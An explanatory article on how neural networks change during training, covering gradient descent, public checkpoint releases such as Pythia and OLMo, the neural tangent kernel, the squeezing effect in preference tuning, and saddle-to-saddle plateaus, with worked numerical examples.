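# Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks: Phase Transitions and the Formation of Representations During Training

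## What changes during training and how it is tracked

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The function has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Training changes them in small steps, each based on a sample of examples, until the outputs are good. A large language model has billions of parameters and may go through hundreds of thousands of steps. Learning dynamics refers to how a network's parameters, predictions and internal representations change from one training step to the next, and also to the study of those changes.

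Researchers who study learning dynamics ask how a network acquires its abilities, and which data or training steps are responsible for them. Most of the research addresses the first question. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* that work on learning dynamics usually aims to describe training, not to assign responsibility to its stages. The second question also matters in practice. Someone who finds a racial bias in a finished model will want to know whether it came from pretraining or later fine-tuning, but the model's parameters are not labelled with their origin.

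### One training step

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. This loss is 0 if the probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. People usually report the average loss over many tokens.

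The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly, so moving every parameter a little way against its entry lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets how far to move. Computing the gradient over trillions of tokens at every step would take far too long, so each step uses only a small sample of the data, the batch. The whole rule is

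$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x)$$

where θ_t stands for all the parameters after t steps, B_t for the batch, |B_t| for the number of examples in it, and ∇ℓ(θ_t, x) for the gradient of the loss on example x. One application of the rule is one training step. The procedure as a whole is gradient descent.

Gradient descent can be illustrated with a network that has a single parameter, θ. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)², which is smallest at θ = 3, and training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.1. The gradient is 2(θ − 3), or −6 at the start, so the first step moves θ to 0.6. This reduces the distance to the best value from 3 to 2.4, and every further step multiplies the distance by 0.8 again.

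Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit in which η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, so the jumps merge into a continuous curve. Gradient flow obeys the equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where L is the loss over the whole dataset and t is now the learning rate times the number of steps. In the toy case, the distance to 3 decays as 3e^(−2t). At t = 0.1 that gives 2.46, against 2.4 for the one real step, so the approximation is decent. Gradient flow appeals to theorists because they can solve its equations exactly for some simplified networks, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

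The approximation fails when the steps are too long for the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. The toy loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. At η = 1 its parameter alternates between 0 and 6 forever, and at any larger η it diverges. More generally, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss diverges along any direction with a curvature above 2/η.

With many parameters, curvature is a table of numbers called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for parameter i changes as parameter j changes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the table would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers compute summaries instead of writing it out. A common summary is sharpness, the curvature along the most steeply curved direction (the Hessian's top eigenvalue). Simon and colleagues report that when each step uses the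 full dataset, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Real training can therefore run at the limit of the range where gradient flow is a reliable approximation.

Zhang and colleagues analyse two refinements that working systems add to the basic rule. With momentum, each step follows a running total of past gradients in which older ones count for less. With weight decay, each step also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Momentum matters for the question of credit because each batch keeps affecting parameter updates for some time after its own step. The learning rate usually varies too. In OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, it rises from zero over the first 2,000 steps and then slowly declines (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*).

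### Inside the network

Most current language models are transformers. A convenient example is the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which has 32 layers that process the text one after another. The model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes this running sum as a shared channel through which the network's parts exchange information.

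Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes a weight for that token and each one before it, then adds a mixture of their information in those proportions. OLMo 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. A multilayer perceptron works on each position separately, and Barez and colleagues connect it with transforming features and retrieving facts.

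A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input, often that list of 4,096 numbers after some layer. A feature is a property of the input that one can read from a representation, often as a direction in it. Reading a direction means multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers by a fixed weight and adding up the results. If the total is high for French text and low for everything else, the direction encodes "French". Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, so that turning it up or down changes the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. They add this requirement because a property can be readable in a representation even when the rest of the network doesn't use it.

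A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. It can be drawn as a diagram whose nodes are attention heads, perceptrons or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. Many of the circuits researchers have described are small, involving a few heads out of a thousand, and cover one narrow skill.

### Loss, behaviour and internals

Simon and colleagues point out that the equations of training are known and that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient along the way. In this respect, training is easier to study than the subjects of most sciences. It is still difficult because billions of numbers change at once and depend on one another, so researchers follow a few summaries. They track the loss, the model's behaviour on chosen tasks (how many questions of some kind it gets right), and its internals, such as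 whether a given feature or circuit exists yet.

The three can move at different times. Take an invented case, a small model that trains on ordinary text with a few two-digit sums scattered through it. The researcher saves the model at five moments and measures three things: the average loss, the share of sums involving a carry that the model answers correctly, and how often a simple classifier can tell from the representation in the middle layer whether a sum involves a carry. (Always guessing "no carry" would be right 55% of the time.)

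| Training step | Average loss | Carry sums answered correctly | Carry read correctly from the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.10 | 0% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 3.20 | 1% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 3.05 | 2% | 88% |
| 12,000 | 3.03 | 74% | 97% |
| 20,000 | 2.98 | 98% | 98% |

Most of the fall in the loss comes before step 5,000 and has nothing to do with arithmetic. Between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the model's internals change, but its answers hardly improve because later layers do not yet use the carry. The answers then improve within 2,000 steps, but the improvement is not visible in the loss. If answer digits make up one token in ten thousand, going from random guessing among ten digits (a loss of 2.3) to certainty lowers the average loss by only 0.00023.

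This model learned to add around step 11,000 if judged by its behaviour, but some thousands of steps earlier if judged by its internals, and its loss curve doesn't show when it learned. The same mismatch also occurs in real models, and Barez and colleagues caution that behaviour and internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. Any claim that an ability appeared suddenly, itself a disputed notion, depends on whether someone measured behaviour, internals or loss.

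### Checkpoints and public training runs

To fill in a table like that one, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the network's parameters saved at different steps of training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model as it was at that step, examine its internals, and give it tests that nobody had thought of when the checkpoint was saved.

For years, outsiders mostly had access to only a model's final checkpoint. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed well-known model families and counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. The limited research on language models during training relied largely on models or checkpoints that were not public.

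Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one set of eight on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model received the same data in the same order, about 2.1 million tokens per step. The team saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps to the end, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. It also released a tool that reconstructs the batches, so researchers can list exactly which text a model trained on between one checkpoint and the next.

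Researchers can use checkpoints saved during training to study questions that they could not answer with only the finished model. Biderman and colleagues found that models were no likelier to memorise passages seen late in training than those seen early. They also found that in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occur in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training.

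The Allen Institute for AI was similarly open about longer training runs. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) released models of 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. It also provided hundreds of checkpoints and the means to reconstruct every batch. OLMo 2 followed with models of up to 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints.

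Researchers now routinely study these runs without having taken part in them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which abilities appear in nine models from four public families. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares human brain activity with the representations of OLMo 2 7B at ten checkpoints, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints.

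The spacing of checkpoints limits what a study can find. The comparison of nine models used about twenty checkpoints for each, within the first trillion tokens of training. That leaves gaps of tens of billions of tokens, or thousands of steps, so a change that took a thousand steps would look like a single jump. Close spacing is most useful early in training, because so much happens then. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 Pythia checkpoints, 11 of them from the first 512 of 143,000 steps.

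More recent releases also cover the stages after the main run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released checkpoints and data for every stage of training. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then went through a shorter "midtraining" on selected material and an extension to longer texts. In post-training, it learned from example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also released checkpoints for each stage.

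With checkpoints from before and after a training stage, anyone can compare the model at those two points, but it is harder to work out what in the stage made the difference. In the second stage of OLMo 2, the data become richer in mathematics and high-quality text while the learning rate falls steadily to zero, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Walsh and colleagues also ran this stage three times for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the data in a different order each time. They averaged the resulting parameters, so the model that people download does not lie on any single training path.

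Public training runs are still uncommon. *Amuro and Char* (2024) reports that only a small subset of large language models came with intermediate checkpoints at the time. The largest recent addition is K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters from the Abu Dhabi institute IFM. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes checkpoints from every stage of training. Reuters contrasted the release with OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer neither their models for download nor the data used to train them (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). Most of what outsiders know about how language models develop therefore comes from open models, and only the developers of closed models can check how far this knowledge applies to their own.

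## How one training step changes predictions on other examples

A network uses the same parameters for every input, so a training step on one example also changes its predictions on others. For example, training on a picture of a 4 may raise the probability the network assigns to "4" when it is shown a picture of a 9. For a single small step, a short formula approximates the size of these changes.

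A simple case is a linear model with two weights, which multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, so the output is 0 for every input. The model trains on the example u = (1, 0), whose target is 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of this loss is the error (output minus target, here −1) times the input, so one step moves the weights to (0.1, 0). This raises the output on u to 0.1. It also raises the output on another example, o = (0.8, 0.6), to 0.08, although the model has not trained on o. The output on (0, 1) would stay at 0, and the output on (−0.8, 0.6) would fall to −0.08.

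A neural network behaves in much the same way if the step is small. Write f(u) for its output on u, y_u for the target and ∇f(u) for the gradient of the output rather than of the loss. The step moves the parameters by −η times the error times ∇f(u), and the output on o then changes by roughly

$$\Delta f(o) \approx -\eta\,\big(\nabla f(o)\cdot\nabla f(u)\big)\,\big(f(u)-y_u\big)$$

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Here it measures how similar the two gradients are, so the change on o is minus the learning rate times this similarity times the error on u. In the linear model, the gradient of the output is the input, so the similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The error is −1, and the change is 0.08, as before. The formula is exact for linear models but approximate for networks, because a network's gradients change during the step.

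### The neural tangent kernel, lazy and rich training

The neural tangent kernel is the table of these similarities for every pair of examples. Here it is for three inputs to the linear model:

| | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018. If the kernel stays fixed during training, the network behaves like a linear model with transformed inputs. Simon and colleagues explain that, for squared-error losses and small steps, theorists can then calculate the network's final predictions without training it.

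Whether the table stays fixed depends largely on the scale of the network's initial weights. For example, a network with two weights in a row multiplies its input x first by b and then by a. Its output is abx, and the similarity between inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)xx′. Suppose it learns to output 1 for x = 1, starting from b = 0 and taking very small steps. If a starts at 10, b only has to reach about 0.1 and a barely moves, so a² + b² goes from 100 to 100.02. If a starts at 0.1, both weights have to grow to about 1, so a² + b² rises from 0.01 to 2, a factor of 200.

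In the first kind of training, which researchers call lazy, the kernel and the internal features barely change. In the second kind, called rich, both change substantially. The two-weight network is too small to show features forming, because every entry in its table grows by the same factor. Simon and colleagues reproduced a better demonstration by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons was trained to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 30, its weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used.

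Width, the number of neurons in a layer, matters for the same reason. A standard rule divides the initial weights by the square root of the width, which keeps signals from growing as they pass through the layers. Very wide networks that follow this rule train lazily. Each weight changes negligibly, but there are so many weights that the output still changes a lot. Dividing the last layer's initial weights by the width instead of its square root forces larger changes elsewhere in the network, and the network learns features.

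The lazy regime is much easier to analyse, but calculations based on it often overestimate how many examples a real network needs because they leave out feature learning. A real network may also move from one regime to the other during training. A late move from lazy to rich is one proposed explanation of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after fitting its training data.

### Three factors in a change of prediction

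Classifiers and language models output probabilities, which complicates the formula slightly. They first compute a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one step into three factors:

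$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx -\eta\,A(o)\,K(o,u)\,G(u)$$

Here π(o) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers on example o. The factors are easiest to read from right to left.

G(u) is the error on the training example. With the usual loss, it is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. K(o, u) is the neural tangent kernel again, except that each pair of examples now has its own table, with a row and a column for every possible answer. It converts the error on u into changes to the logits on o. Because probabilities must add up to 1, A(o) subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities on o, from each logit change.

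Suppose a model distinguishes only 4s, 9s and 0s and trains on a picture of a 4, for which it currently gives each answer a probability of one third. The error G is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the learning rate and the kernel together amount to a factor of 0.3, the step subtracts 0.3 times G from the logits for a picture of a 9, changing them by (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). If the model's probabilities for that picture were 10% for 4, 80% for 9 and 10% for 0, the weighted average of these changes is −0.07. Subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of about 0.27, −0.03 and −0.03. After the step, the model gives the picture of a 9 a 13% probability of being a 4, up from 10%.

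Ren and Sutherland observed this in a small network trained on handwritten digits. A large training step on a 4 raised the probability of "4" for pictures of 9s and had almost no effect on pictures of 0s. Over many steps such effects built up, and the network gave "9" extra probability on pictures of 4s. Ren (2025) adds in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the pattern fades as training converges. It would therefore be easy to miss in the finished network.

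For a language model, the same calculation applies at each token of an answer, and the contributions of all the tokens in the training answer add up. The similarities now depend on the answers as well as the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to reduce refusals of harmless requests, uses the decomposition to study how training on some prompts makes a model refuse others. It simplifies the problem by looking only at the first token of each reply.

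Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia models and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 prompts with good answers and tracked the probabilities of other possible replies to 500 of those prompts. The probability of the training answer rose throughout. Rephrasings of it became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. This fits the formula, because the upward push on similar answers weakens as the error shrinks, while the growing probability of the training answer leaves less for everything else. Scrambled versions of the answer, which have little in common with ordinary text, became less likely from the start.

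Training also made the model steadily more likely to answer a question with a good answer to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

### The squeezing effect

Fine-tuning often includes examples of what a model should not write. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the model. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, but several groups had noticed that both often become less likely during DPO. The loss can still decrease as long as the rejected answer falls faster, and the lost probability must move to other responses.

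Ren and Sutherland found that when training pushes an answer down, much of the probability it loses goes to whichever other answer was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from softmax. In a simple classifier where only the last layer trains, pushing an answer down with strength *s* raises the logit of each other answer by *s* times that answer's current probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest boost. The table shows one such step with *s* = 1, applied to either an unlikely answer, D, or the most likely one, A.

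| Answer | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing D down frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than ten, nearly all of it from B and C. If people prefer B, the step has made the model worse even though it didn't penalise B. Pushing A down is much less harmful, and all the other answers gain probability.

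Ren and Sutherland proved that, in this kind of classifier, the penalised answer always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it. The other alternatives gain just as much if all answers start out equally likely, but they tend to lose probability if one answer dominates. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced their simulations, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same advantage for the most likely alternative in reinforcement learning on language models.

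In the language models, the probabilities of all the replies that Ren and Sutherland tracked eventually fell during DPO, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred answer. In one experiment this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90. A model that puts so much probability on its most likely tokens may start to repeat itself, which is a known problem after preference tuning.

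The account also predicts that the effect should be worse after longer fine-tuning on good answers, because this makes rejected answers less likely before DPO begins. The other replies did lose probability faster in that case. Ren and Sutherland also tried making rejected answers more likely, by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO. At that point, the model was slightly worse than a conventionally trained one, with judges preferring its replies about 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. Squeezing was also weaker, as expected, but the modified model had trained on twice as many answers, so the win rates alone don't establish that weaker squeezing caused the improvement.

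The proof for the simple classifier covers only the downward push, but DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. At the first token, both answers follow the same prompt, so the two pushes cancel for every token except those that begin the preferred and rejected answers. At later tokens, the preceding words differ and the pushes cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland leave this interaction for later work.

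Later papers examine when squeezing is harmful. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that handle both images and text, and attributes the harm to rejected answers that the model already rules out easily. According to the paper, preference training is not inherently flawed but needs a limit on how strongly it pushes against such answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* links squeezing to curvature, because errors grow fastest along directions where the loss curves sharply. Its remedy, a small adjustment to the output layer during training, improved DPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

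Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of answers that earn low rewards. The model has usually just produced these answers, so they tend to be fairly likely, and the danger should be smaller. But *SPS* (2026) argues that repeated squeezing makes a model's answers less varied and leaves it fewer chances to discover better reasoning. Ren describes a related problem in wrong answers to maths questions, where training penalises the correct steps along with the mistakes. Exempting the tokens where the penalty did most harm raised average scores on maths tests.

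### From one step to many

The formula describes a single step, but the balance between its terms can change during training. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) give an example in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*. They trained a small network on artificial data with three classes, for which they could calculate the true probability of each class. When an example had a wrong or unlikely label, the network's prediction first moved towards the true probabilities and then turned towards the label it was given, which they call a zig-zag path.

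A simplified calculation shows why the path turns. Suppose ten similar examples should all have the target +1, but one has the wrong label, −1. The network starts by predicting 0 for all of them, and the similarity between the mislabelled example and each of the others is 0.8. At first, the nine correct examples push the mislabelled example's prediction up with a strength of 9 × 0.8 × 1 = 7.2, while its own label pulls it down with a strength of 1. Later, the correct examples might have errors of only 0.05 each, while the mislabelled example's prediction has reached 0.8. The upward push is now 9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.36 and the downward pull is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8, so the prediction turns back towards the wrong label.

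Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network trained on photographs, but only after smoothing out the large fluctuations between steps. Stopping training early can therefore give better predictions on mislabelled examples than continuing until the network fits every label. The researchers used this finding to train a second network on smoothed predictions from the first, which worked better than training on the original labels, especially when many of those were wrong.

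These explanations assume that similarities between examples stay reasonably stable. An example that strongly affects another early in training should still do so later, though the similarities need not be constant, as they are in the lazy regime. For handwritten digits, Ren and Sutherland measured the kernel directly. The ranking of similarities between digits was unsettled for about the first 30 of 1,000 epochs and fairly stable afterwards, even as the similarities themselves grew or shrank. Computing the kernel for a language model required too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound from changes in the model's predictions. This is weaker evidence, because the kernel is supposed to explain those same changes. The assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning than for pretraining, when the network is still forming most of its features.

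Small errors in the formula can also accumulate over thousands of steps, and the basic version leaves out momentum. Even if the formula is exact for each step, later steps can shrink or magnify a change that an earlier step made. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, each step shrinks such a change by a fifth, so only 11% remains after ten steps. If the loss curved downwards equally strongly, each step would multiply the change by 1.2, making it about six times as large after ten steps. Zhang and colleagues track this with the Hessian at each later step, and sum the resulting effects to estimate what a whole stage of training contributed.

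## Why the loss stays flat and then drops: saddle points

Where the loss curves downwards, small changes to the parameters grow from one step to the next. This growth can explain why, during training, the loss often hardly falls for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then drops quickly. On this explanation, the plateau occurs near a saddle point, a parameter setting where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.

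The network with two weights in a row, whose output is ab times its input, has a saddle point where both weights are 0. Suppose it should output a positive number s for an input of 1, so the loss is ½(s − ab)². When both weights are 0, changing only one of them leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero. Raising both slightly lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. If the weights start close to 0, the gradient is small and training begins slowly.

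### The simplest case

Write m for the product ab, the output the network has learned so far. Under gradient flow, m changes at a rate of (a² + b²)(s − m). The first factor is the network's neural tangent kernel. In lazy training it is large and nearly constant, so m moves quickly at first and slows down as it approaches s. With small initial weights, the kernel itself starts near zero and has to grow. Weights that start out equal stay equal, which makes a² + b² the same as 2m, and the equation becomes

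$$\tau\,\frac{dm}{dt} = 2m\,(s-m)$$

Here τ is a time constant, which is larger when the learning rate is smaller. As long as m is small, it grows exponentially, and it grows faster for a larger s. Near the target, the factor s − m brings the growth to a halt. The result is an S-shaped curve,

$$m(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/m_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

where m₀ is the starting value. The curve reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/m₀ − 1).

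Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this curve for two-layer linear networks of any width. Neurons in a linear network only add up weighted inputs, so two layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but they learn differently. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value measures the strength of the link. Under certain conditions the patterns don't interact during training, and the network learns each one along its own S-shaped curve, with the pattern's singular value as the target s.

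The table shows a network learning two patterns, with singular values of 4 and 1. Both start at a strength of 0.001.

| Time (in units of τ) | Strong pattern (s = 4) | Weak pattern (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.749 | 0.03 |
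| 5 | 4.00 | 0.957 | 0.00 |

The strong pattern reaches half strength at about 1.04τ and the weak one at about 3.45τ, so the loss falls in two steps. Smaller initial weights make the steps more distinct. If both patterns start at one millionth, they reach half strength at 1.90τ and 6.91τ, but each rise, once under way, takes as long as before.

Between 0 and 2τ, the weak pattern becomes about fifty times stronger but hardly affects the loss. Each training step in this period multiplies the pattern's strength by roughly the same factor, so the steps just before the second drop contribute no more to the drop than much earlier steps do. It is therefore wrong to attribute the drop to the data the network saw at that moment.

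The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the initial weights line up with the patterns in the data. To check how much the alignment matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The patterns competed for neurons, which delayed learning somewhat, but the predicted curves were still a good approximation. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same data, though the researchers expected this to depend on the task.

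### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as the one between animals and plants, before finer ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) uses the two-layer linear network to explain why. In one example, the network receives an item's name (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to produce its properties.

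In a slightly expanded version, all four items can grow, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Singular value decomposition then gives four patterns. The times in the table assume a starting strength of 0.001. The last column shows what each pattern, once learned, adds to the network's prediction that a salmon can fly.

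| Pattern | Relative strength | Half learned at | Effect on "a salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5τ | +0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ | +0.25 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5τ | −0.5 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ | 0 |

Broad distinctions are stronger here because they account for more of the data. The researchers proved this for a class of artificial datasets in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch. In other kinds of hierarchy, the network may learn a lower level first if the groups at that level are dissimilar enough. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes how a linear network, trained on a dataset similar to the researchers' artificial ones, learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The paper also measures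 how the influence of one example on another changes during training.

The network also makes temporary mistakes. Before it can tell a canary from a salmon, it treats both as typical animals and partly predicts that a salmon can fly. This prediction would approach 0.5 if the stages were fully separate, and it returns to 0 as the network learns the third pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's temporary false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. No training example labels salmon as able to fly, so an error at an intermediate checkpoint doesn't necessarily come from a faulty example.

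A network with a single layer shows none of these effects. It has no plateaus and never predicts that salmon can fly, because the strength of every pattern approaches its target s as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Every pattern therefore reaches half its target strength by 0.69τ, whatever the value of s.

### From one saddle to the next

At 2τ in the first table, the network is near another saddle point. It has learned the strong pattern, so the gradient for that pattern is almost zero. The gradient for the weak pattern is also small because the weights that carry it are still tiny. Researchers use the term "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" for training that moves past a series of such points.

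Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extended the account to other kinds of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They describe a layer as a collection of units, which are neurons in an ordinary layer, heads in an attention layer, and kernels (small filters that scan an image) in a convolutional layer. They call a function simple if a network of the given kind needs few units to compute it.

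Their explanation starts with a narrow network at a point where its gradient is zero. Suppose we replace one of its neurons with two copies that have the same input weights, and split the output weight between them, 30% to one and 70% to the other. The wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. But it has a spare neuron that could improve the fit, so this point is usually a saddle. Shun-ichi Amari and Kenji Fukumizu discovered such constructions in 2000. Zhang, Saxe and Latham added more, including the ones that training visits in their experiments, and showed that the principle also applies to convolution and attention.

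These saddles are connected by regions that gradient flow cannot leave, called invariant manifolds. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many networks, a neuron whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. As long as such a relationship holds, a network with 50 neurons may behave as if it had only one or two. A small disturbance at a saddle can make one more unit act independently. The network then follows the invariant manifold for that larger number of effective units until it reaches a good solution with them, typically the next saddle.

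Each transition therefore makes the learned function a little more complex. A linear network adds a pattern, which raises the rank of its weights. A network of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, adds a kink to a function made of straight pieces. A convolutional layer adds a kernel, and an attention layer adds a head. In simple versions of all these networks, Zhang, Saxe and Latham observed that the loss stayed flat while the network effectively used one unit, then dropped as it began to use two.

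### Transitions caused by data and by initial weights

The network stops at a simple solution only if one part of it grows well ahead of the rest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found two ways this can happen.

In linear networks, the separate stages come from differences in strength between patterns in the data. All neurons grow together, but they grow faster along the strongest pattern. If the weights start at a scale of ε, then when those along the strongest pattern reach a size of about 1, those along the next are still at roughly ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the patterns' singular values. With ε at one millionth and the strongest pattern four times as strong as the next, this is about 0.00003. If the next pattern is 90% as strong, it is about 0.25, and the two stages largely merge. During the plateau, many neurons are active, but their weights are all multiples of the same pattern, so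 the weight matrix is low-rank.

In other networks, the cause is chance differences between the initial weights. For example, in linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax, two sets of weights inside each head multiply each other, so a larger head grows at a faster relative rate. A basic equation for this kind of growth is dv/dt = v². Suppose two units start at 0.01 and 0.008. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller is only at about 0.04, so a lead of 25% has become a factor of 26. Under ordinary exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at 25%. The weights here are sparse during the plateau, with one large unit and the rest near zero.

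The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect on its plateaus. Adding heads to a linear self-attention model shortened its plateaus, because with more heads the largest initial values lie closer together. When all patterns were made equally strong, the linear network kept only its initial plateau, while the attention model's plateaus became shorter but did not disappear.

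They also tested the account on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Networks with 1,000 hidden neurons learned to tell two digits apart, starting from weights of about one millionth. Their loss fell in two steps, each as one singular value of the first layer's weights grew. The second plateau was longer for digits that are hard to distinguish. The singular value that governs this plateau in the linear network was 3.90 for 0s and 1s but 1.38 for 3s and 5s.

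The distinction between low-rank and sparse weights comes from an analysis of two-layer networks. If it also held in larger models, weight patterns could help identify what caused a transition. Low-rank weights would suggest that the data determined what the network learned next, and sparse weights would suggest that the initial weights determined which unit learned it. In both cases, the data would still determine what there is to learn.

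### Proofs and open steps

Zhang, Saxe and Latham proved that the saddles and the regions between them exist in networks of any depth that fit their definition. They also proved that the strongest pattern outgrows the others in a simplified version of early training in linear networks. They argue only heuristically that training then follows the whole route from one saddle to the next. Mathematicians have proved this for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights, but only in the limit of vanishingly small initial weights. For ordinary linear networks, the route is established only if the initial weights line up with the data, as in the solution by Saxe and colleagues. Otherwise, researchers understand how training approaches the first saddle after the start, but not how it approaches later ones.

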